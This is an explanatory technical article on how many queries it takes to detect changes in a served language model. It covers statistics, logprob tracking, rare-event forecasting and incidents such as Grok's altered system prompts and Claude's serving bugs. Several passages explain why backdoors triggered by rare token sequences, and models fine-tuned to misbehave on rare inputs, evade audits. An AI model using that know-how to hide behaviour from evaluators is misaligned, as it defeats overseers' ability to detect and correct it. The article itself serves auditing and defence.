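# How many inputs it takes to detect and describe a change in a language model's behavior

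## What is being compared, and what a query can show

Detecting change in a language model means using a limited number of test inputs to find out whether two versions behave differently, and how. The earlier or trusted version is called the reference, and the version under suspicion is called the candidate. An evaluator, who may be a customer, a regulator or a member of the developer's own staff, sends both versions probes, which are inputs meant to bring out a difference, and compares the outputs. Because probes take money and time, the evaluator has a query budget, which is the number of inputs they can send, counting repeats.

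Most people use a language model through an API, an interface that takes their input over the internet and returns the model's output. Providers typically offer a fixed version under a fixed name (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*). Developers, researchers and regulators rely on that version staying the same but have no practical way to check.

### From an input to a sampled token

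A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each input token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer combines the vectors with one another and with large tables of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same from one input to the next. A saved copy of the weights is called a checkpoint. The vectors the layers compute are called activations. There is one for each layer and token position, and they differ with every input.

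From the last layer's activation the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function known as softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If token *i* has logit *z_i*, its probability at temperature *T* is

P(i, T) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The system draws one token at random with these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Temperature controls how random the draw is. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the top-scoring token, and at zero the system always takes that token. The log probabilities are the logarithms of the probabilities at a temperature of 1.

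Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, and that further training raised the logit of "no" by 0.2 and left the other two alone:

| | yes | no | maybe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference: logit | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.0 |
| Reference: probability at T = 1 | 49.0% | 44.4% | 6.6% |
| Reference: log probability | −0.713 | −0.813 | −2.713 |
| Candidate: logit | 2.0 | 2.1 | 0.0 |
| Candidate: probability at T = 1 | 44.6% | 49.3% | 6.0% |
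| Candidate: log probability | −0.807 | −0.707 | −2.807 |

An evaluator who sees only text sampled at temperature 1 would need well over a thousand answers from each version to tell them apart reliably. At temperature 0, one answer from each is enough, because the reference answers "yes" and the candidate answers "no". This works only because the two tokens were nearly tied; if "yes" had led by a wide margin, the text at temperature 0 would not have changed. When the top two tokens are this close, the log probabilities shift by about 0.1, and one query to each version is enough to detect the shift if the noise is smaller than that.

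A model's responses always contain some noise. Providers process many customers' requests together in batches, and the other requests in a batch slightly alter the arithmetic. Successive requests may also run on different processors. When Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 over two weeks, the log probability of a given token fluctuated around an average. A mismatch between two single responses is therefore weak evidence of a change, and the evaluator has to test whether two distributions of responses differ.

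### How a served model changes

The system that answers a customer's query includes a checkpoint, a system prompt (standing instructions that the operator places before the user's text), settings such as the temperature, and the software and machines that run them.

Some changes alter the weights. Fine-tuning trains a model further and typically changes all of its weights slightly. A low-rank adapter, or LoRA, is a form of fine-tuning that takes less computing power. It leaves the original weights alone and trains small matrices that add a correction to them. Quantization stores the weights at lower numerical precision, which saves money but introduces rounding errors throughout. A provider can also put a different model behind the same name. While monitoring commercial endpoints (individual models as served by individual providers) for *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin,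 Lalanne and colleagues (2026) saw one change abruptly. The provider, Together AI, confirmed in its public changelog that it had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512.

Other changes leave the weights as they were. Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, had three such incidents in 2025. In February users noticed that its system prompt now included the line "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". As Nolan (2025) reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, the xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had pushed the change without asking anyone for confirmation.

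In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts on unrelated subjects. In a statement that VentureBeat reprinted, the company blamed an unauthorized change to the prompt, which had bypassed code review and directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

The July incident came from an update that fed Grok outdated instructions. Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise of Hitler, and the update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation at length. Staff ran ablations (removing parts of a system to see what each contributes) and traced the behavior to a few lines, including one telling Grok that it was not afraid to offend the politically correct. NDTV quotes xAI as saying the cause was "independent of the underlying language model".

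If xAI's accounts are right, comparing Grok's weights before and after would have shown no difference in any of the three cases. Reading the published prompts can't replace sending queries either. xAI began publishing its prompts after the May incident, but the programmer Simon Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line about political correctness is missing from their published history.

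Faults in the machinery are harder to see because they may strike only some requests. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a public incident report on its Claude models, dates one bug to August 5 to September 4, 2025, with a growing impact in the last week, and a second to August 26 to September 5. The technical postmortem that followed described three faults, which InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) goes through:

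- A routing error sent some requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, it hit 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.
- A misconfiguration of one type of server corrupted the generation of tokens for three models, for between four days and about a week.
- A compiler bug in the step that picks out the highest-scoring tokens affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

Anthropic denied ever lowering quality on purpose but admitted, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, that the faults went unnoticed internally for too long. The 16% misrouting rate in the worst hour helps explain why. If requests were misrouted at random, ten probes in that hour had about a 17% chance of all being routed correctly, and a misrouted probe would reveal the fault only if the answer was visibly worse.

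In a more recent case, detecting a change depended on the choice of tests. In April 2026 Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming agent, that capped the length of the agent's messages. Weeks of internal testing had shown no regression. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company then ran a broader set of evaluations, and one showed a 3% drop. The same post describes two other faults in the product, a lower default for reasoning effort and a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning. None of the three affected the API, so an evaluator who tested the models there would have found them unchanged.

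A provider can also change a model's behavior only for certain requests. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the model at first performed worse on prompts about building highly capable AI, and users were not told. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic's documentation listed modified prompts and small fine-tunes among the methods used. Anthropic backed down after protests (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Probes about cooking or French history could not have shown this limit. A backdoor is even harder to detect, because the hidden behavior appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

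### Three tasks, and a fourth that resembles them

An evaluator can ask three different things about such changes, and the May 2025 Grok incident serves to tell them apart.

Change detection tests whether the candidate differs from the reference at all. Chauvin and colleagues adopt a definition under which two APIs are equivalent only if their responses have the same distribution for every prompt. A good detector would have raised an alarm on May 14. It would also raise the same alarm over a harmless change of processor, because it doesn't show what changed or whether the change matters.

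A behavioral shift test measures one behavior the evaluator chose in advance and checks whether it has changed by more than a set tolerance. For Grok, the behavior could have been the share of replies to non-political posts that mention South Africa, with a tolerance of one percentage point. Such a test does not flag harmless changes, which is its main advantage over change detection. However, hardly anyone would have thought to measure that share before May 14.

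Model diffing tries to find and describe a difference that nobody has specified. It produces a statement, such as "the candidate brings up South Africa in unrelated threads", which the evaluator then has to check on fresh inputs. In July, xAI ran ablations to find the cause of a difference that users had already found. The company could delete lines of the prompt one by one, whereas an outsider has only the model's answers to start from.

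"Fingerprinting" most often means model identification, or working out which known model sits behind a service. Chauvin and colleagues also cite work that applies the term to detecting tampering and to identifying the hardware and software a model runs on. LLMmap, an early example of model identification described in *Say Shibboleth* (2026), sends eight probes and uses a trained classifier to name the model version from the answers. *AdaptPrint* (Li, Zhang and Meng, 2026) writes questions to suit the service under test and compares its answers with those of 27 candidate models. This method ranked the right model first 80.6% of the time across 18 system prompts.

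An identification tool should recognize a model despite a system prompt or a light fine-tune. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) even optimizes its probes so that the answers survive further training and quantization, to establish that one model derives from another. A change detector instead needs probes whose answers change when almost anything else does. An identification tool that still recognized Grok on May 14 would have been working correctly. Both tools should detect when a provider swaps in a different model, as Together AI did, but a "same model" result from an identification tool is weak evidence that nothing else has changed.

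### What each level of access returns

With black-box access, an evaluator sends an input and sees only the text the model returns. A one-token answer is a single draw from the vocabulary. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a survey of how outsiders can assess AI companies, finds that third parties often get only this access, at the developer's discretion. The access may also be brief. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, mention two outside evaluators who had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

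Grey-box access provides token probabilities as well as text. Charnock and colleagues use the term more broadly to include access to some activations, but the narrower sense matches what commercial APIs offer. On OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models, Chauvin and colleagues found that 23% of the endpoints they could reach return log probabilities for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens at each step. One query to such an endpoint then returns several continuous numbers along with a token.

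White-box access lets an evaluator read the model's weights and activations. A model with 32 layers and an activation vector of 4,096 numbers at each layer produces 131,072 activation values for every token it reads. An evaluator who has both checkpoints can detect a change without sending a query by subtracting one set of weights from the other, but the subtraction does not show how the change affects the model's behavior.

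An evaluator with more access to a model usually needs fewer queries. The exceptions are changes outside the part the evaluator can see. For example, testing a checkpoint on the evaluator's own machine won't reveal a provider's system prompt or routing errors. A bug in the step that selects tokens, like the one in Claude Haiku 3.5, can corrupt the text while the logits remain correct, so checking the logits would not reveal it.

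### Scoring a test

A test for change usually reduces the responses to a single score that tends to be higher when the two versions differ, and reports a change when the score passes a threshold. The false alarm rate is the probability that the test reports a change when there is none, and power is the probability that it reports a change when there is one.

Suppose an evaluator compares a model with itself four times and gets scores of 1, 2, 3 and 5, which reflect only noise. Comparing the model with four altered versions gives scores of 4, 6, 7 and 9. A threshold of 3.5 detects all four altered versions, so the power is 100%, but it also flags the self-comparison that scored 5, so the false alarm rate is 25%. Raising the threshold to 5.5 removes the false alarm but misses the altered version that scored 4, which cuts the power to 75%.

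ROC AUC is the area under the curve that plots power against the false alarm rate. It measures how well the scores separate changed models from unchanged ones, without fixing a threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen changed model scores higher than a randomly chosen unchanged one, with ties counting half. The example has 16 such pairs, and the changed model scores higher in all but one (4 against 5), so the ROC AUC is 15/16, or about 0.94. The value is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test.

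This makes ROC AUC useful for comparing methods, but a high value does not guarantee a tolerable number of false alarms. A monitor that tests an API every hour runs 8,760 tests a year, so with a false alarm rate of 1%, it would report about 88 changes in a model that never changed. Continuous monitoring therefore needs a much stricter threshold than a single audit does, and a stricter threshold lowers the power unless the evaluator sends more probes.

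## Calculating how many queries a change requires

The number of queries a test needs depends mainly on how often the change appears and how large it is relative to the noise. Two formulas cover most cases. Both assume that the evaluator draws inputs independently from the same mix that the model receives in use.

### Seeing a behavior at least once

Suppose the candidate insults the user on a share *p* of inputs. One random input misses the behavior with probability 1 − p, and *n* independent inputs all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. An evaluator who accepts a probability δ of missing it sets (1 − p)^n equal to δ and solves for n:

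n = ln(δ) / ln(1 − p)

For p = 1% and δ = 5%, this gives 2.996 / 0.01005 = 298.1, so the evaluator needs 299 queries.

| Share of inputs with the behavior | Queries for a 95% chance of seeing it | Queries for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| One in a million | about 3 million | about 4.6 million |

For a rare behavior that occurs at rate p, about 3/p queries give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Conversely, if n answers contain no insult, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. This bound is weak for a large service. After 300 answers with no insults, the true rate could still be 1%, which would mean 10,000 insults a day for a service that sends a million replies a day.

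The formula is also accurate only if the evaluator recognizes the behavior every time. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) used a language model as the judge and found that it caught 77% of medical answers known to be subtly harmful. At that detection rate, a behavior that occurs on 1% of inputs is detected on only 0.77%, so the number of queries required rises from 299 to 388.

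The share p depends on how many inputs can bring the behavior out and how often each one does. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to several small open models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose its top-scoring token. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74.0% of the requests drew at least one harmful answer. A tester can therefore learn little about an input from a single harmless answer, or about other inputs from thousands of harmless answers to that one.

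### Comparing two rates

One insult from the candidate doesn't show that anything has changed, because the reference may insult people too. The evaluator has to compare rates. Let the true rate be p₁ in the reference and p₂ in the candidate, and collect n answers from each. The difference between the two observed rates varies by chance from one test to the next, and its standard error, the usual measure of that variation, is

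SE = √( [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n )

For a false alarm rate of 5%, the test reports a change when the observed difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For 80% power, the true difference must lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold. Setting p₂ − p₁ equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives a more general version. For rates of 5% and 10%, the formula gives 432 answers per model. A slightly more careful calculation sets the false alarm threshold using the average of the two rates, since an unchanged model would have only one rate. That gives 435 per model, or 870 in total. The same calculation for other pairs of rates shows how quickly the cost rises:

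| Rate in the reference | Rate in the candidate | Answers needed per model |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 76 |
| 5% | 10% | 435 |
| 50% | 55% | 1,565 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,319 |
| 5% | 6% | 8,158 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 23,511 |

Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number of answers needed. A difference of five points also takes many more answers to detect around 50% than around 5%, because answers vary most when both outcomes are equally likely. Kaplan saw this effect with 30 questions about self-interest, each worded six ways. Qwen3.5-9B gave the desired answer about 95% of the time when it reasoned first, and the smallest detectable drop was about 3 points. Llama 3.1 8B gave it about 63% of the time, and the smallest detectable change was 8 to 11 points.

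An evaluator who has the reference model on their own machine can measure its rate almost exactly before querying the candidate. Distinguishing a rate of 5% from one of 10% then takes about 185 queries to the candidate.

Sending the same inputs to both versions also reduces the number of inputs needed. Some inputs provoke insults from almost any version of a model. If the two versions receive different inputs, one may get more of these by chance, and the test must be large enough to account for that. Using identical inputs largely removes this source of variation, and the variance of the difference falls by twice the covariance between the two sets of scores. Suppose both versions run at temperature 0, and the candidate insults the user on every input where the reference did, plus another 5% of all inputs. Only one pair of answers in twenty then differs, so about 150 inputs are enough instead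 of 432.

Matching the inputs saves less when each answer is a random draw, because it doesn't reduce the noise from sampling answers. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separated this noise from the noise due to the choice of inputs for more than 100,000 pairs of models, and found that the sampling noise is usually larger. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models had to differ by 11 points for the result to be significant. Matching the problems cut this to 8 points, and also averaging many answers to each problem cut it to between 2 and 4. Each extra answer requires another query, however, and under Miller's formula a new input reduces the error at least as much as another answer to an old one. Repeating inputs is therefore useful mainly when good inputs are scarce.

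Lowering the temperature can reduce sampling noise without additional queries, but Miller advises against it because it changes the quantity being measured. For example, if a model's chance of answering correctly on a true-or-false test is spread evenly between one third and 1 across questions, its expected score is 67% at a temperature of 1 and 75% at a temperature of 0. This distortion is acceptable for detecting whether anything has changed, but not for estimating the rate that users experience.

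### A small change everywhere, or a large one on rare inputs

How a change is distributed across inputs matters most for the query budget, and an average does not show it. For example, two altered models can each differ from the reference by an average of 0.1 percentage points. In the first, the probability of answering "yes" rises from 50.0% to 50.1% on every input. In the second, nothing changes on 999 inputs out of 1,000, and on the remaining one the model always does something outrageous that the reference never does.

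| What the evaluator sees | Slight change on every input | Total change on one input in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities, with noise well below 0.1 points | 1 query to each version | 2,995 queries for a 95% chance |
| Sampled text only | about 3.9 million answers per version | 2,995 queries for a 95% chance |

Reading probabilities reduces the cost of finding the first change from millions of answers to one. It does nothing for the second, because the evaluator still has to send an affected input. Make the outrageous behavior a hundred times rarer, one input in 100,000, and 3,000 random probes have only a 3% chance of including one. (Text alone can be enough for a slight change when two tokens are nearly tied, as in the earlier example of "yes" and "no".)

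Fine-tuning usually changes every weight, so a model trained to misbehave on rare inputs may also give slightly different probabilities on ordinary ones. An evaluator could detect this difference without ever seeing the misbehavior, but would not learn what the misbehavior is.

Sometimes the rare condition that reveals a change is a setting rather than an input. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice that was three-quarters harmful and compared it with a version fine-tuned only on correct advice. When the models reasoned before answering, their answers about self-interest differed by about 1 point, which is within the noise. With reasoning switched off, the gap was 30 points, and fewer than 40 independent answers per version would usually be enough to detect a gap that large. An evaluator who tested only with reasoning on could have run many queries without detecting the change.

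A secret trigger is the extreme case of a rare condition. Suppose a backdoor activates when the input contains one sequence of three tokens. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, there are 150,000³, or about 3.4 × 10¹⁵, possible sequences. A million different guesses have about one chance in 3.4 billion of including the right one. At a million guesses a second without repeats, reaching a 50% chance would take more than 50 years. Longer inputs improve the odds if the trigger works anywhere in the text. A random input of 1,000 tokens contains 998 overlapping sequences of three, so a million such inputs have about one chance in 3.4 million of including the trigger.

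This calculation assumes that the attacker chose the tokens at random and that only the full sequence has any effect. An ordinary phrase would be easier to guess, but if the attacker used three words from a list of the 1,000 most common, a billion combinations would still be possible, far more than most query budgets allow.

### Why the simple counts are too low

The probes in real sets are not independent. If an evaluator writes 300 probes by rewording 30 questions, the answers within each group tend to agree, and the set carries less information than 300 separate questions would. Miller found that allowing for shared passages tripled the standard error of an Anthropic model's score on DROP, a reading test in which many questions share a passage. The required number of inputs grows with the square of the standard error, so inputs as correlated as those would raise it from 435 to about 4,000.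 Because of this correlation, Kaplan counts 180 reworded probes as 30 units when calculating uncertainty.

Rewording is still useful for finding rare behavior. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 innocuous rewordings of each harmful request. They estimated that Llama-3.1-8B would respond harmfully to one request about spreading xenophobia about once in 8 million tries, but to its riskiest rewording 28% of the time. So an evaluator should not assume that one wording represents the rest, even though paraphrases should not be counted as independent evidence about an average rate.

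The judge that scores the answers introduces another shared error. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, finds that ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% too small in two applications because they didn't account for the choice of judge and the wording of its instructions. Sending more inputs doesn't remove this error. It matters less when one judge with fixed instructions scores both versions, since any bias that affects them equally cancels in the difference, but the comparison will still miss a change that the judge can't detect at all. In Kaplan's comparisons, random inconsistency in the judge's labels accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variability.

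Comparing a model with itself directly checks these calculations. Kaplan put every question to each of 40 model configurations twice. At 95% confidence, about two of the 40 self-comparisons should have shown a false difference on self-interest, and two did. The same study also found that readings of the unmodified Qwen model varied by up to about 3 points between servers, a source of error that asking twice on one server would miss.

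Evaluators often raise the risk of a false alarm by testing the results as they come in. Someone who tests at the 5% level after each of five equal batches, and stops at the first significant result, has about a 14% chance of a false alarm, or about 19% with ten batches. Sequential tests, such as the one in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024), keep the false alarm rate below a chosen limit however often the evaluator checks.

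Testing many behaviors has a similar effect. An evaluator who checks 20 independent behaviors at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm when nothing has changed. The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% by 20 and test each behavior at the 0.25% level. Telling a 5% rate from a 10% rate then takes 828 answers per model instead of 435, but the same answers can serve for several behaviors if the inputs can elicit them. The software library *evalci* (2026) offers two less strict corrections. Holm's method also limits the chance of any false alarm but misses fewer real changes. The Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported changes. The library applies either correction to every comparison an evaluator runs, including those they might prefer not to report.

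Combining all the behaviors into one score avoids the correction but can hide the change. In a preliminary run by Kaplan, the overall score across seven behaviors did not change, while self-interest shifted by about 18 points. Picking out the largest shift after seeing the data tends to exaggerate it, so Kaplan measured self-interest again with new questions and found a shift of 12 points.

### Forecasting behavior too rare to observe

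Three million queries is too many for most evaluators, but a behavior that occurs once in a million replies will still occur every day on a large service. Several methods try to estimate such rates from far fewer samples.

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate how often a model gives harmful answers. They make an unsafe copy of the model by adding a vector to its activations that pushes it toward harmful answers. They then sample answers from the copy and weight each harmful one by how much less likely the original model was to write it. If the copy writes a certain answer 1,000 times as often as the original does, that answer counts as one thousandth of a harmful answer. The weighted average estimates the original's rate. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of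 around one in 10,000. Plain sampling would need almost 30,000 answers for a 95% chance of seeing such an event once. But the method requires access to the model's weights, so an ordinary API customer can't use it.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model and keep shifting the sampling budget toward partial answers that look likely to end in the rare event. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) estimates probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹ by breaking each one into a chain of larger probabilities. For instance, a one-in-a-billion event might consist of nine stages, each with a one-in-ten chance once the previous stage has happened, and an evaluator can measure a one-in-ten chance with few samples.

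These methods estimate how often known inputs produce a behavior. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead try to predict what will happen on inputs that nobody has sent yet. For each evaluation input, they measure the elicitation probability *q*, the probability that the model's answer shows the behavior. Even when every answer looks safe, some inputs have a higher *q* than others, and the method extrapolates from the highest values.

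It converts each probability into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln q), which rises as q rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, implies that for many distributions the logarithm of the share of inputs scoring above ψ is close to a straight line when ψ is high:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

Here S(ψ) is that share, and a and b are constants. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it. In the following made-up example, the evaluator has measured about 1,000 inputs, and the score rises by 0.5 each time the share falls tenfold:

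| Share of inputs scoring at least this high | Score ψ | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | −2.0 | 0.06% |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | −1.5 | 1.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | −1.0 | 6.6% |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | −0.5 | 19% |

The worst input in the evaluation fails about once in 90 tries, and the worst of 100,000 inputs is forecast to fail about once in 5.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 questions about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for two Claude models and their base models. The forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50, although 72% were within a factor of ten. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was off by 2.4 orders of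 magnitude and underestimated the probability 72% of the time, compared with 34% for their method. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is.

In most of these tests, the behavior was one fixed harmful sentence, whose probability the evaluator can compute directly from the token probabilities. An evaluator who sees only text has to estimate each elicitation probability by asking the same question many times. Jones and colleagues used at least 100 answers per question for Claude 3.5 Haiku, and at that rate 1,000 evaluation inputs would require at least 100,000 queries. With forecast errors this large, comparing the forecasts for a reference and a candidate would reveal only a very large change in rare behavior, unless the errors for the two versions happened to cancel.

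The forecast also depends on assumptions that an evaluator can't fully check in advance. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, identify two of them. The line must stay straight far beyond the measured scores, and the evaluation set must already contain the kinds of input that will cause the worst failures. They applied the method to real user prompts that a public collection marks as toxic, and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. These results may differ from the earlier ones because of the inputs. Jones and colleagues generated all the questions about a substance from one prompt, so their evaluation and deployment sets were much alike, whereas real users' prompts vary much more.

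Schwarzer and Niekum also give the probability that an evaluation misses a kind of input that later turns up in use. If that kind makes up a share ε of all inputs, the evaluation has M inputs and the deployment has N, the probability is

(1 − ε)^M × [1 − (1 − ε)^N]

If one prompt in 100 million is dangerous, an evaluation of a million prompts has a 99% chance of containing no dangerous prompts, while a deployment of ten billion would contain about a hundred. If scores on ordinary prompts carry no information about the dangerous ones, they can't be used to forecast these failures. A well-hidden backdoor has this property, because the model's answers may come no closer to the hidden behavior until the trigger appears.

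## Detecting any change from the probabilities of one token

A slight change that affects every input can take millions of sampled answers to detect, but very few queries if the API returns token probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues introduced a method for this in 2025, called logprob tracking. It involves sending the API the letter "x", which is unrelated to whatever may have changed, and requesting one token in reply. The log probabilities ("logprobs") returned with that token are then compared between two occasions.

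### Why an unrelated input works

Full fine-tuning and quantization change nearly every weight, so even a model trained further only on medical advice computes slightly different logits after "x". A new system prompt also changes these logits, because the model reads it before the "x". Such a change would leave the probabilities unchanged only if its many small effects happened to cancel out for every token the API reports.

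The softmax function also passes a change in one logit on to the other tokens. If the logit of token *i* changes by a small amount δ_i, its log probability changes by approximately

Δ log p_i ≈ δ_i − Σ_j p_j δ_j

The sum is the average change in the logits, weighted by each token's probability. In the earlier example with "yes", "no" and "maybe", only the logit of "no" rose, yet the log probabilities of "yes" and "maybe" both fell by about 0.09.

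Logarithms make unlikely tokens useful too. If a token with a probability of 0.1% gains 0.1 in its logit, its probability rises by only about 0.01 percentage points, but its log probability rises by about 0.1. The only noise comes from the computation itself, because the log probabilities describe the distribution before the model samples an output token.

### Why identical requests return different numbers

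Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. It adds 4 to 1,230, rounds 1,234 down to 1,230, adds another 4 and gets 1,230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,238, which rounds up to 1,240. A language model does an enormous number of such sums for every token.

Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post from an AI company, traces the noise to the number of requests that the server processes together. To keep the processor busy, the software splits its sums differently for small and large batches, and the batch size depends on how many other customers are sending requests. The post also shows that a common explanation, that the many cores of a graphics processor (GPU) finish in an unpredictable order, is mostly wrong. Repeating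 the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gives results that are identical to the last bit. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), on the serving software SGLang, also identifies varying batch sizes as the largest source of the noise.

Even at temperature 0, an unchanged model can give many different answers to the same prompt. Thinking Machines asked a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The most common answer appeared only 78 times, so two answers picked at random would differ at least 92% of the time.

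Providers could remove this noise. Thinking Machines rewrote the relevant operations so that the order of addition no longer depends on the batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out the same. Generation was slower, and in a test with a smaller model, 1,000 answers took 42 seconds instead of 26. On fixed hardware with such software, one query and a check for exact equality would be enough to detect a change. But *DiFR* (2025), a paper on verifying a provider's computations, points out that real deployments often mix several types of GPU and different serving software. Mixture-of-experts models add another source of variation, because each token passes through only a few of many subnetworks, and which ones it uses can depend on the other requests in the batch.

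*Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured the noise in token probabilities by running the same questions 50 times alongside varying other requests, using four models on four types of GPU. The noise grew with the batch size but was much the same for every model and GPU. Probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 fluctuated noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 hardly moved. The logits fluctuated about equally at every level of probability, but the softmax function shrinks the effect of these fluctuations when a probability is near 0 or 1. With two tokens at 50% each, a fluctuation of 0.04 in one logit moves the probabilities by about 1 percentage point, but with one token at 99% it moves them by only 0.04 points. Each run used a single GPU, so a commercial service that spreads requests over many machines probably has more noise.

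### Logprob tracking, step by step

Because of this noise, Chauvin and colleagues compare averages over repeated requests.

1. Send "x" ten times to the reference and ten times to the candidate, asking for one output token and its log probabilities. If the two are the same API on different dates, the evaluator must have saved the reference responses before the change.
2. List every token that appears in any of the 20 responses. An API returns only the most likely tokens, so some responses will lack some tokens on the list. Fill each gap with the lowest log probability in that response, because a missing token can't be more likely than the ones returned.
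3. For each token, average the log probabilities over the ten responses from each side.
4. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, and average these differences over all *n* tokens. With ā_i for the average log probability of token *i*, the score is

S = (1/n) Σ_i | ā_i(reference) − ā_i(candidate) |

5. Pool the 20 responses, split them at random into two groups of ten, and compute S for the split. Repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of random splits with an S at least as large as the real one, and a p-value below the chosen false alarm rate counts as a change.

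The last step is a permutation test, which doesn't assume a particular noise distribution because it uses the responses to estimate how large S gets by chance.

The following made-up example has only four responses from each side, and the API returns only the top two tokens. The values in brackets are filled in.

| Response | "Hello" | "It" | "The" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference 1 | −0.58 | −1.52 | (−1.52) |
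| Reference 2 | −0.60 | −1.50 | (−1.50) |
| Reference 3 | −0.60 | −1.50 | (−1.50) |
| Reference 4 | −0.62 | −1.48 | (−1.48) |
| **Reference average** | **−0.60** | **−1.50** | **−1.50** |
| Candidate 1 | −0.68 | (−1.47) | −1.47 |
| Candidate 2 | −0.70 | (−1.45) | −1.45 |
| Candidate 3 | −0.70 | (−1.45) | −1.45 |
| Candidate 4 | −0.72 | (−1.43) | −1.43 |
| **Candidate average** | **−0.70** | **−1.45** | **−1.45** |

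The differences are 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05, so S is 0.20 / 3, or about 0.067. Eight responses can be split into two groups of four in 70 ways. Swapping Reference 4 with Candidate 1, for example, reduces S to about 0.053. Only the actual split and the same split with the group labels exchanged reach 0.067, so the p-value is 2/70, or about 0.029. This is below the 5% false alarm rate, so the evaluator reports a change.

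Filling gaps can also hide part of a change. In the example, if the true log probability of "The" in the reference was −1.75, it rose by 0.30, but the test counts only 0.05 of that rise.

The number of responses limits how strict the test can be. With four from each side, the p-value can't fall below 2/70 if the evaluator checks every split, and an hourly monitor using this threshold could raise about 250 false alarms a year. With ten from each side, there are 184,756 possible splits, and the strictest threshold gives at most about one false alarm in ten years. Averaging ten responses also reduces the noise to about a third of that in a single response. For a single token with bell-shaped noise, a 5% test on ten responses from each side has an 80% chance of detecting a shift of about 1.3 times the noise's standard deviation.

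These false alarm rates assume that the responses are interchangeable when nothing has changed. Ten requests sent in the same second may share a batch or a machine, and so have the same rounding errors. The two sets of responses can then differ consistently even though the model is the same. Spreading the requests over several hours reduces this risk.

### How small a change the test detects

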